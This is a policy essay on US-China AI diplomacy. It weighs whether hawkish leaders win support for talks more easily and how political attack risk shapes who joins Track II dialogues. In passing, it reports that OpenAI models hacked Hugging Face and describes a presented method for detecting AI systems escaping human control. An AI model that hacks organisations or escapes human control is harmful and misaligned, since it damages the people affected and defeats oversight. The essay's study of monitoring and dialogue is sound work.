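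The second pair of treaties shows the contrast more clearly. George W. Bush's 2002 agreement with Russia relied on inspection rules from an older treaty. Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", but the Senate approved it unanimously. Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 made broadly similar cuts and had its own inspection rules. Obama promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons and won approval by 71 votes to 26, with support from about a third of the Republicans who voted. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have relied on a "trust us" argument, but legislators didn't believe that Obama had made the best deal available.

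The treaty with weaker verification won Senate approval more easily, apparently because senators trusted the man who had signed it. This should trouble anyone worried about naive agreements, because a hawk's reputation can shield a careless agreement from criticism as well as a sound one.

Four treaties are too few to prove the point, though, and their circumstances differed. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, which gave senators a new reason for doubt. Republicans may also have wanted to deny Obama a victory. Kreps and colleagues concede that their model can't separate the two motives, because a very hawkish senator and a very partisan one would vote the same way.

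No senator has had to vote on the AI dialogue, so nobody can demand concessions from Trump or anyone else in return for ratifying it. But some Americans who want cooperation seem to offer similar concessions in advance. The Problem Solvers Caucus did so by including a tough line on cyber activity in its September 2026 letter to Trump. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called that month for cooperation, but also for keeping the restrictions on chips and slowing China's progress. Beijing objected to Amodei, whereas Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the extra weapons that Carter and Obama promised, so winning support in Washington this way may cause more trouble with China than it did with Russia.

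### The leader on the other side

China's leader has no voters to reassure, and Goldfien argues that this changes which kind of leader is best placed to make peace. A hawk's credibility with the public is valuable in a democracy, but it matters little in a country without competitive elections, where a dove's eagerness to cooperate matters more. Goldfien's best pairing is therefore a hawk who faces voters and a dove who doesn't, such as Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, or Begin with Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

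These are only two cases, and the labels "hawk" and "dove" are hard to apply. Goldfien counts Sadat as a dove, while Cukierman and Tommasi had counted him as a hawk because he had fought a fairly effective war against Israel. If scholars disagree in hindsight, voters will often disagree as events happen.

Few people in Washington would call Xi Jinping a dove, so Trump and Xi don't match Goldfien's pairing. Still, the argument suggests why Beijing might like dealing with a hawkish president, since a promise is more useful from someone who can win support for it at home. The argument may also help explain the nuclear statement of November 2024, which Biden agreed to eleven days after his party lost the presidential election, when voters could no longer punish him. Trump can't run again either, although his party had midterm elections to fight in 2026.

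### Three senators in May

Bessent described the planned talks on CNBC in May, speaking of "best practices for AI". He called the United States and China the two "AI superpowers" and said America was the undisputed leader. Semafor asked senators what they thought and found that the debate didn't follow party lines.

James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration. He wanted the two countries to discuss limits on AI "just so there is some kind of international agreement", and pointed out that the technology would threaten China as well as America. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department official, was "not opposed" but wanted details. He thought the two most powerful countries needed some basic relationship. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, feared the talks would lead to theft of intellectual property and said he didn't see a path to cooperation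 at that point.

Bessent's stated aim was best practices, but Lankford went further in his answer and spoke of an international agreement, which is closer to what Sanders wanted. If Sanders had used Lankford's words, some of his critics would probably have called them naive.

Blumenthal's answer doesn't fit the hawk's advantage very well, because a hawk's proposal should have reassured him about talks and didn't. But senators may be the wrong people to look at, since the theory is about voters who know less than the president, and a senator can ask for briefings. Three interviews are also far too few to measure opinion in the Senate.

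### New York in September

Bessent and He Lifeng led the New York meeting that included the first session of the new dialogue, but it is less clear which officials handled AI for each side. China's commerce ministry announced the session on Thursday 24 September. The known American contribution was Bessent's proposal for an incident channel.

In public, Trump was rejecting almost everything of that kind. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", claimed that China wanted the same, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg, who reported on both the administration's public position and its private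 diplomacy, concluded that they weren't fully consistent.

They are easier to reconcile if "guardrails" means rules for American companies. A promise to warn Beijing about an accident doesn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from building anything, so Trump could reject regulation and accept the warning system without contradicting himself. Accepting a joint slowdown or a treaty would contradict that position. The day before, Amodei had also asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, but as the last step in a series that included a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. Bessent's proposal overlaps with only the least demanding part of Amodei's.

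Trump's public statements also make it harder to attribute the calm reception to the hawk's advantage. That argument depends on voters seeing a hawk vouch for cooperation and concluding that it must be sensible, but on the morning of 24 September Trump said publicly that nothing needed to change. A week earlier, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had told ABC News that the two presidents didn't need a formal agreement, only to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries", which Xi came closer to doing than Trump did.

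Reactions to the New York session from named hawks or Democrats in Congress are hard to find. This silence doesn't prove approval, because the Chinese announcement came on the day of a presidential summit with a crowded agenda, and many members may have been too busy to notice it. The Problem Solvers Caucus announced its letter the same day, which doesn't suggest that Congress was eager to accuse Trump of appeasement.

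### Party, alarm and a smaller agenda

Party loyalty alone explains part of the difference between Sanders and Bessent. Republicans have reason to attack a senator on the left and spare their own Treasury secretary. Nixon's staff understood this. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, expected trouble from the Republican right over the 1972 agreements with Moscow but observed that in practice "they have nowhere else to go".

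Party loyalty alone can't explain the difference, because Democrats often support Republican agreements. In the treaty votes that Kreps and colleagues list, at least 96 per cent of voting Democratic senators backed every agreement that a Republican president had signed. Only 7 per cent of voting Republicans supported Bill Clinton's nuclear test ban in 1999. A hawk's advantage would produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation would be that most Democrats already wanted arms control, so a Republican who offered it had few opponents left. Trump was in a similar position in 2026, because Democrats who favour talks with China can hardly call him an appeaser for holding them.

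Biden's experience also suggests that party matters more than toughness. His administration's chip controls ought to count as hawkish, but Republicans in Congress still accused it of naivety when he met Xi at Woodside. Mattes and Weeks did find an advantage for hawks in a survey experiment that assigned party and reputation separately, but the two are rarely so easy to separate in actual politics.

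Alarm over new models is another possible explanation. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its ability to find flaws in software in April 2026, and OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards had kept closed American models from helping his staff defend themselves, so the staff used an open Chinese model. Stories like this make contact with China look more useful, whoever proposes it.

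In the invented example, if such alarm raised voters' initial estimate that talks are wise from 40 to 70 per cent, a proposal from the hawk would raise it further to about 97 per cent, and one from the dove to about 76. Both politicians would gain from the alarm, but the gap between them would shrink by about half, so it should have helped Sanders more than Bessent. But Mythos was announced in the same month as the attacks on Sanders, so alarm alone can't explain why Bessent had an easier time a few weeks later.

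Sanders and Bessent asked for very different things. Sanders gave Chinese scholars a public platform, wanted a treaty against superintelligence and had proposed a freeze on American data centres. Bessent offered to discuss how to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. A voter could reasonably support one man's proposals and oppose the other's without caring which man was the hawk. The Geneva talks of 2024 support this explanation. A Democratic administration ran them, but it kept the agenda small and excluded chips from the negotiations, and named members of Congress said little about the talks.

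The smaller agenda and party loyalty probably account for most of the difference. Reputation probably adds something too, but nobody has measured how much. A survey could do this fairly easily by describing the same AI incident channel to everyone while varying the proposer's party and whether the proposer was a hawk or a dove. Another version could have the proposer ask for a treaty. Until someone runs such a survey, the claim that only Trump could have opened these talks is a guess. Mattes and Weeks thought in 2018 that he might benefit from a hawk's advantage over North Korea, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz explained in a companion article why they doubted it.

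### Talks or chips?

Accusations of appeasement against Trump over the AI talks themselves are hard to find. The stronger case against him is about chips. Several Democratic senators condemned his December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip as a danger to national security. In April 2026, Crawford and Mast called for an end to Beijing's access to American technology, a position that is hard to reconcile with the H200 sales, though it isn't an accusation of appeasement.

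Critics are right to treat chip sales and an incident channel differently. Selling China advanced chips is a concession, because China gains computing power it can't easily make for itself. Xi's request for looser controls at the September summit is weak evidence that the sale invited further demands, because Beijing was already asking for looser controls before the H200 decision. Through an incident channel, by contrast, each country warns the other about accidents.

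Trump's reputation for toughness also protects him less on chip sales than on a hotline, from which no American company earns comparable profits. A hawk is persuasive only while voters can't think of another motive. ABC News reported that Trump had consulted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about AI. Nvidia profits from sales to China, so a critic of the H200 decision can suspect commercial lobbying where a supporter sees a hawk's considered judgement.

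## How do these costs change who takes part and what is discussed?

Trump can survive being called an appeaser because he has his party's support and can't run again. An expert invited to a workshop in Beijing has to think about what the same accusation would do to their career, and some careers would suffer much more than others.

### An invented invitation

Suppose the organisers of a Track 1.5 workshop on AI and biological weapons invite a retired general and a mid-career official who hopes for a political appointment. Each values taking part at 10 points and faces a 10 per cent chance of a public attack. An attack would do the general 30 points of harm, so the expected harm is 3 points and the general goes. An attack would do the official 200 points of harm, because a senator could bring it up at a confirmation hearing. The official's expected harm is 20 points, twice the value of taking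 part, so the official stays away.

Nobody has attacked the official, and there was only a one in ten chance that anyone would have. The official and the other person may understand Beijing's behavior equally well, but the official has more to lose. Changing the numbers shows whether other people would take part.

| Person invited | Value of going | Chance of attack | Cost of attack | Expected loss | Decision |
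|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retired general** | 10 | 10% | 30 | 3 | Goes |
| **Mid-career official** | 10 | 10% | 200 | 20 | Stays away |
| **The same official, after the president endorses such talks** | 10 | 4% | 200 | 8 | Goes |
| **Consultant with Chinese clients** | 30 | 10% | 200 | 20 | Goes |
| **Official who wrongly puts the chance at 2%** | 10 | 2% | 200 | 4 | Goes |

If the chance of attack tripled to 30 per cent, the general would still go, with an expected loss of 9. A harsher campaign against engagement would therefore reduce the number of mid-career participants long before it discouraged retired ones. People with a commercial reason to attend and people who misjudge political risk would also keep coming, and hawks have good reason to dislike both results.

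### Who is on the lists?

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists eight American delegates to the October 2025 meeting in Beijing. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led them. The others were the National Committee's president, a Stanford researcher, a consultant on Chinese technology, a trade association executive, an insurance executive and two people from investment firms. The American list includes nobody from a company that builds frontier AI. The 16 Chinese delegates included the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits and the head of an AI strategy institute.

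A retired admiral led the delegation, which fits the invented example, but most of the other members were in business. Some of them, like the consultant in the table, may have had professional reasons to value the meeting more. The agenda is a simpler explanation, since the group also discussed semiconductors, rare earths and wireless networks.

Military dialogues fit the example better. According to The Wire China (2024), half a dozen of America's most senior retired officers met Chinese counterparts in Beijing in early November 2023. The American group included a former NATO commander and a former director of the National Security Agency. Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to sound out the Chinese side before Biden met Xi.

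The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue fits this pattern less well. *Brookings' Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes both teams as "national security technology experts". The Americans include Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden and discussed the dialogue's glossary with China Daily. Either man could plausibly serve a future Democratic president, yet both take part openly. An attack does less harm to an aspiring appointee's prospects if the people who make the appointments approve of the talks.

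Xu and Sun (2024) write in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, and that few were technical or industry experts. Sun is well placed to know, because he works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, but they give no count. They also don't suggest that fear of attack kept anyone away.

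Technical experts are scarce in the meetings where former officials discuss military AI and the digital economy, but they have some meetings of their own. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Siddiqui (2025) lists among the Track II efforts, bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who have agreed on some "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. In 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *International AI safety dialogues* offered advice to organisers of meetings where most participants have a technical background.

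### Mark Beall and Steven Kelly

Mark Beall and Steven Kelly, who traveled to China with Karson Elmgren in April 2026, both have unusually strong security credentials. Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He later co-wrote a report on frontier AI risks for the State Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and now runs the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress and the administration. Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff and now works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank.

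They landed in Shanghai on 22 April and left Beijing six days later, the day before the Sanders panel. They spoke at two conferences and held private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. Kelly presented a method for spotting early signs that an AI system is escaping human control. His institute had adapted it from how intelligence agencies watch for an attack. Elmgren explained how developers can monitor their models. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint.

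Kelly and colleagues tried out their ideas on Chinese counterparts, got to know them and looked for common ground. They called this "quiet preparatory work" for an official dialogue and insisted that making common cause on shared risks "is not a concession". They also mentioned a report that Steve Daines, a Republican senator, would lead a bipartisan delegation to the two cities they were visiting. The report appeared two days after they arrived, so it can't have been a reason for going, but it helped them defend the trip.

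Beall defended the talks to conservatives in "Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China", published in *Townhall* on 14 May. He wrote that he had gone "hesitantly, as a skeptic of broad cooperation with China", and he proposed a "competition floor". Above the floor, the United States would tighten export controls and compete as hard as it could. Below it, the two countries would coordinate on weaponised AI and runaway AI, because each threatens both governments whether or not they trust each other. He wanted Trump and Xi to issue one sentence acknowledging the shared risk, and each to name an official to work on it.

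Beall reported that his hosts complained about export controls, limits on renting American computing power and trade blacklists, always in the same order, before asking to talk about managing risk. But he came home calling for tighter controls. That is good evidence that he was not a useful idiot, although he lobbies Republicans and would have had reason to write the same article whatever he heard in Beijing.

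Townhall had also published the column in which Joe Grogan wondered whose side Sanders was on. Beall and Kelly seem to have faced no comparable criticism, although they had met advisers to the Chinese Communist Party in China, while Sanders had hosted two scholars by video. Their security backgrounds may have protected them, much as a reputation as a hawk may protect a president. But they are also far less famous than Sanders, and neither was asking Congress to freeze data centre construction.

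### Reasons that have nothing to do with fear

Organisers may prefer retired officials because Track II reaches governments through them. A former general can brief old colleagues at the Pentagon, which few machine-learning engineers can do. One participant in the 2024 Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that the Biden–Xi summit probably wouldn't have produced results on AI without Track II talks, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The participant had an interest in saying so, but organisers who believe it will tend to invite people with friends in government.

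Retired people also have more time. Beall and Kelly's trip took most of a week, which an engineer might struggle to spare in the month before a company releases a new model.

Employers can keep specialists out of talks with China even if no politician objects. Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggest that AI companies may worry about staff revealing the companies' internal achievements. Government testers face stricter limits. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. These testers can share very little of what they know, though much of it would be useful in the talks.

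The Asia Society paper points to a broader cause of the shortage of specialists in official talks, an "expertise-authority gap". In both governments, the people who know how to test models have little power. The best American testing knowledge is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no authority to stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The government lost a technical expert for political reasons, but the dispute was not about China.

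The paper also says the American team in Geneva lacked technical expertise, a claim that contradicts Scott Singer's account. According to Geopolitechs, the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance did not lead the Chinese delegation. The September 2026 talks were part of the trade consultations, so trade officials were always likely to be prominent.

China also restricts its own specialists. In early 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned AI experts against travelling to the United States, according to GZERO Media. The officials reportedly feared that the experts would reveal China's progress, or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. American scientists may therefore have no suitable Chinese counterparts to meet in the United States.

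Together these explanations probably account for most of the shortage of technical experts. Fear of attack would better explain an absence of people who hope for government jobs, but nobody has shown that unusually few of them take part. Researchers could check this using the National Committee's lists. If the attacks of 2026 deterred people, later delegations should include fewer people with a realistic chance of an appointment, but about as many retired officials and business people as before. If time and expertise matter more, the mix should hardly change.

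### What participants do to protect themselves

Briefing the government before and after a trip, as the Thailand group did, makes it harder to accuse the travellers of acting on their own. It can also make them more useful, as when the retired officers who went to Beijing in 2023 carried questions that serving officials wanted answered. But the briefings are private, so critics may never hear of them, and no known critic has withdrawn an accusation because of one. Chinese participants may also start treating the Americans as messengers for Washington, which would make frank conversation harder.

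In *Topics for track IIs*, published twelve days before the Geneva talks, Guest and Williams (2024) give the most detailed advice on what to leave off the agenda. They worry about two kinds of leak. The first, "proliferation", is passing on knowledge that helps others build AI with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. The second, "unintended capabilities disclosure", is revealing how good a country's AI is when its government wanted to keep that secret.

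The second kind of leak can easily happen by accident. If an American mentions that her company has started checking whether its model can help with cyberattacks, the Chinese delegates may infer that the model has become good at them. A speaker who keeps bringing up one danger may reveal just as much. Guest and Williams note that the listeners could also draw the wrong conclusion, which might be no better.

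They recommend topics that people can discuss without unpublished technical details:

- **Company practice:** how to assess a model's risks before releasing it, and how to bring in outside testers.
- **Regulation:** what each country has learned from its own rules.
- **Limits:** which uses or kinds of AI development both sides would rule out.
- **Spread:** how to keep dangerous AI from reaching third countries.
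- **Published research:** what recent experiments imply about how AI could cause a catastrophe.

Technical safety methods need more care because some, such as training a model on human feedback, also make it a better product. Guest and Williams observe that interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, also seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts. They prefer research with fewer side benefits, such as detecting when a system is behaving abnormally or preventing accidents when several AI systems interact.

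Elmgren, who works at the same institute, discussed interpretability on his trip to China. Talking about published research adds little to what Chinese scientists can already read, so this wasn't necessarily a lapse. The danger would be in explaining unpublished methods, or the practical tricks that make published ones work.

Nobody has shown that following this advice prevents leaks, and testing it would be difficult because the people who benefit from a leak have reason to hide it. Guest and Williams also leave out two of the hawks' main worries: that travellers expose themselves to spying, and that the US government makes concessions just to get a meeting. They admit that some discussions would be more productive if participants could mention unpublished findings. A very cautious agenda may therefore consist largely of material the delegates could have read at home, although they would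 still learn how their counterparts react to it.

Serving officials can go further. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the official dialogue would include sharing testing methods. That may be sensible, but it needs careful preparation. Guest and Williams warn that detailed accounts of how a company tests for misuse could expose a model's design or training data.

### Small subjects and neutral hotels

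When the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began writing a glossary, it picked an unusually narrow subject, in which a hawk would struggle to find a concession. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had already published and didn't look for a compromise definition of each term. According to *Tsinghua CISS's Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they met in Munich again a year later, proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine.

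Agreeing on definitions is slow, but it addresses a real problem. Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that his group and its Chinese counterparts had talked past each other on autonomous weapons until both sides put their definitions in writing. He found that where Americans said "system", the Chinese might say "platform".

Brookings reported in spring 2024 that its dialogue had also produced a shared understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi said much the same that November. The timing suggests that unofficial talks can help bring about an official statement, though it doesn't prove that these talks did.

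The dialogue has taken place mostly in third countries, with online sessions during the pandemic, and has kept "consistent teams" of experts through changes of administration, as Brookings (2025) noted. A neutral venue lets Chinese scientists avoid the trip to America that their officials warned against, and lets the Americans avoid being photographed in Beijing. The arrangement has lasted, but the National Committee's group met in Beijing, so a neutral venue doesn't seem essential.

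That dialogue is also evidence that fear has not confined everyone to harmless subjects. Besides calling for looser chip restrictions, its delegates recommended pilot programmes for Chinese robots in American factories and Chinese batteries to power American AI data centres, ideas that people worried about Congress would probably have kept to themselves.

Many participants appeal to shared interests rather than trust, as Beall did in Townhall, and Bessent called for a "clear-eyed" approach before the Shenzhen summit. This offers limited protection from accusations of naivety. Sanders also appealed to shared interests at the April panel, but Jack Butler still accused him of trusting Beijing.

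### What is lost without specialists

Suppose an American company and a Chinese laboratory both announce that their models refuse 95 per cent of requests for help making a pathogen. Former diplomats can welcome the similar results, but a specialist would ask whether the two tests used the same questions, whether they were in English or Chinese, and whether anyone had tried to trick the models. The tests may have measured quite different things, and two governments that relied on them could both be wrong about the danger.

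The delegates in Beijing in 2025 thought making the two countries' tests comparable was a realistic near-term goal, and that official delegations needed more technical experts. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, also want more scientists in unofficial talks. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps maintain America's nuclear weapons, and they propose that the national laboratories, including a centre at Sandia, help run the dialogues. They have an institutional interest in the idea, but their proposal suggests that at least one security-minded employer doesn't consider such talks disreputable.

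The lack of specialists may matter most when a group changes subject. The retired officials who met in Thailand planned to discuss next how AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Experience commanding forces is useful in a discussion of weapons accidents, but much less useful in one about software that designs proteins.

Xu and Sun expect scientists to make the talks less political and less alarmist. They may be right about politics, but on the Sanders panel two scientists, Tegmark and David Krueger, gave the most frightening estimates of the evening.

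*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper that Siddiqui wrote with colleagues, assigns tests for dangerous capabilities to official talks rather than Track II. It recommends that governments and companies discuss technical standards, and that Track II take up new approaches to safety. Under that plan, the most sensitive technical work needs specialists who work for the government or have its permission, but Kimmel points out that much of the relevant expertise lies outside government. He suggests that Washington ask for public comments before the talks, which would let outside engineers contribute without traveling.

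Younger specialists have a different advantage. In June 2016 the Center for American Progress took seven American and seven Chinese experts to Honolulu for three days. Many were bilingual, had known one another for years and could discuss sensitive issues frankly, which is harder for senior people. About half of them worked mainly on energy, climate and oceans, and US-China relations were better then, so an AI meeting today might be less frank. But a specialist who can tell whether a speaker means "safety" or "security" by *anquan*, without waiting for the interpreter, will notice misunderstandings that a retired admiral may miss.

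This loss would also grow with time. An expert who avoids China at 35 won't have long-standing contacts there at 50, when an AI accident might make them valuable. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has warned that declining academic exchange is leaving a gap in American knowledge of China, according to Beijing Review (2026). The magazine is owned by the Chinese state and has an interest in promoting this view, but American scholars have made the same complaint in their own reports.

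### Does scrutiny keep out careless people?

Scrutiny has probably made some meetings more careful. Guest and Williams chose to discuss two leaks because they expected these to worry policymakers, and then built a list of topics around avoiding them. Hawks can therefore influence the agenda of Track II meetings they never attend, and in this case the influence looks helpful.

Attacks on anyone who meets Chinese experts are much less useful, because they target careful and careless people alike. The cautious official in the invented example stays away from such meetings, while a general who discusses classified systems over dinner still attends.

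Critics could do better by focusing on conduct, such as who paid for the trip, whether the travellers briefed the government, and whether anyone shared unpublished technical work. If careful participants then faced only a 2 per cent chance of attack and careless ones 30 per cent, a careful official would expect to lose 4 points and would go, while a careless official would expect to lose 60 and stay at home. A careless general would expect to lose only 9 and would still accept the invitation, so the organisers would have to screen the generals they invite.
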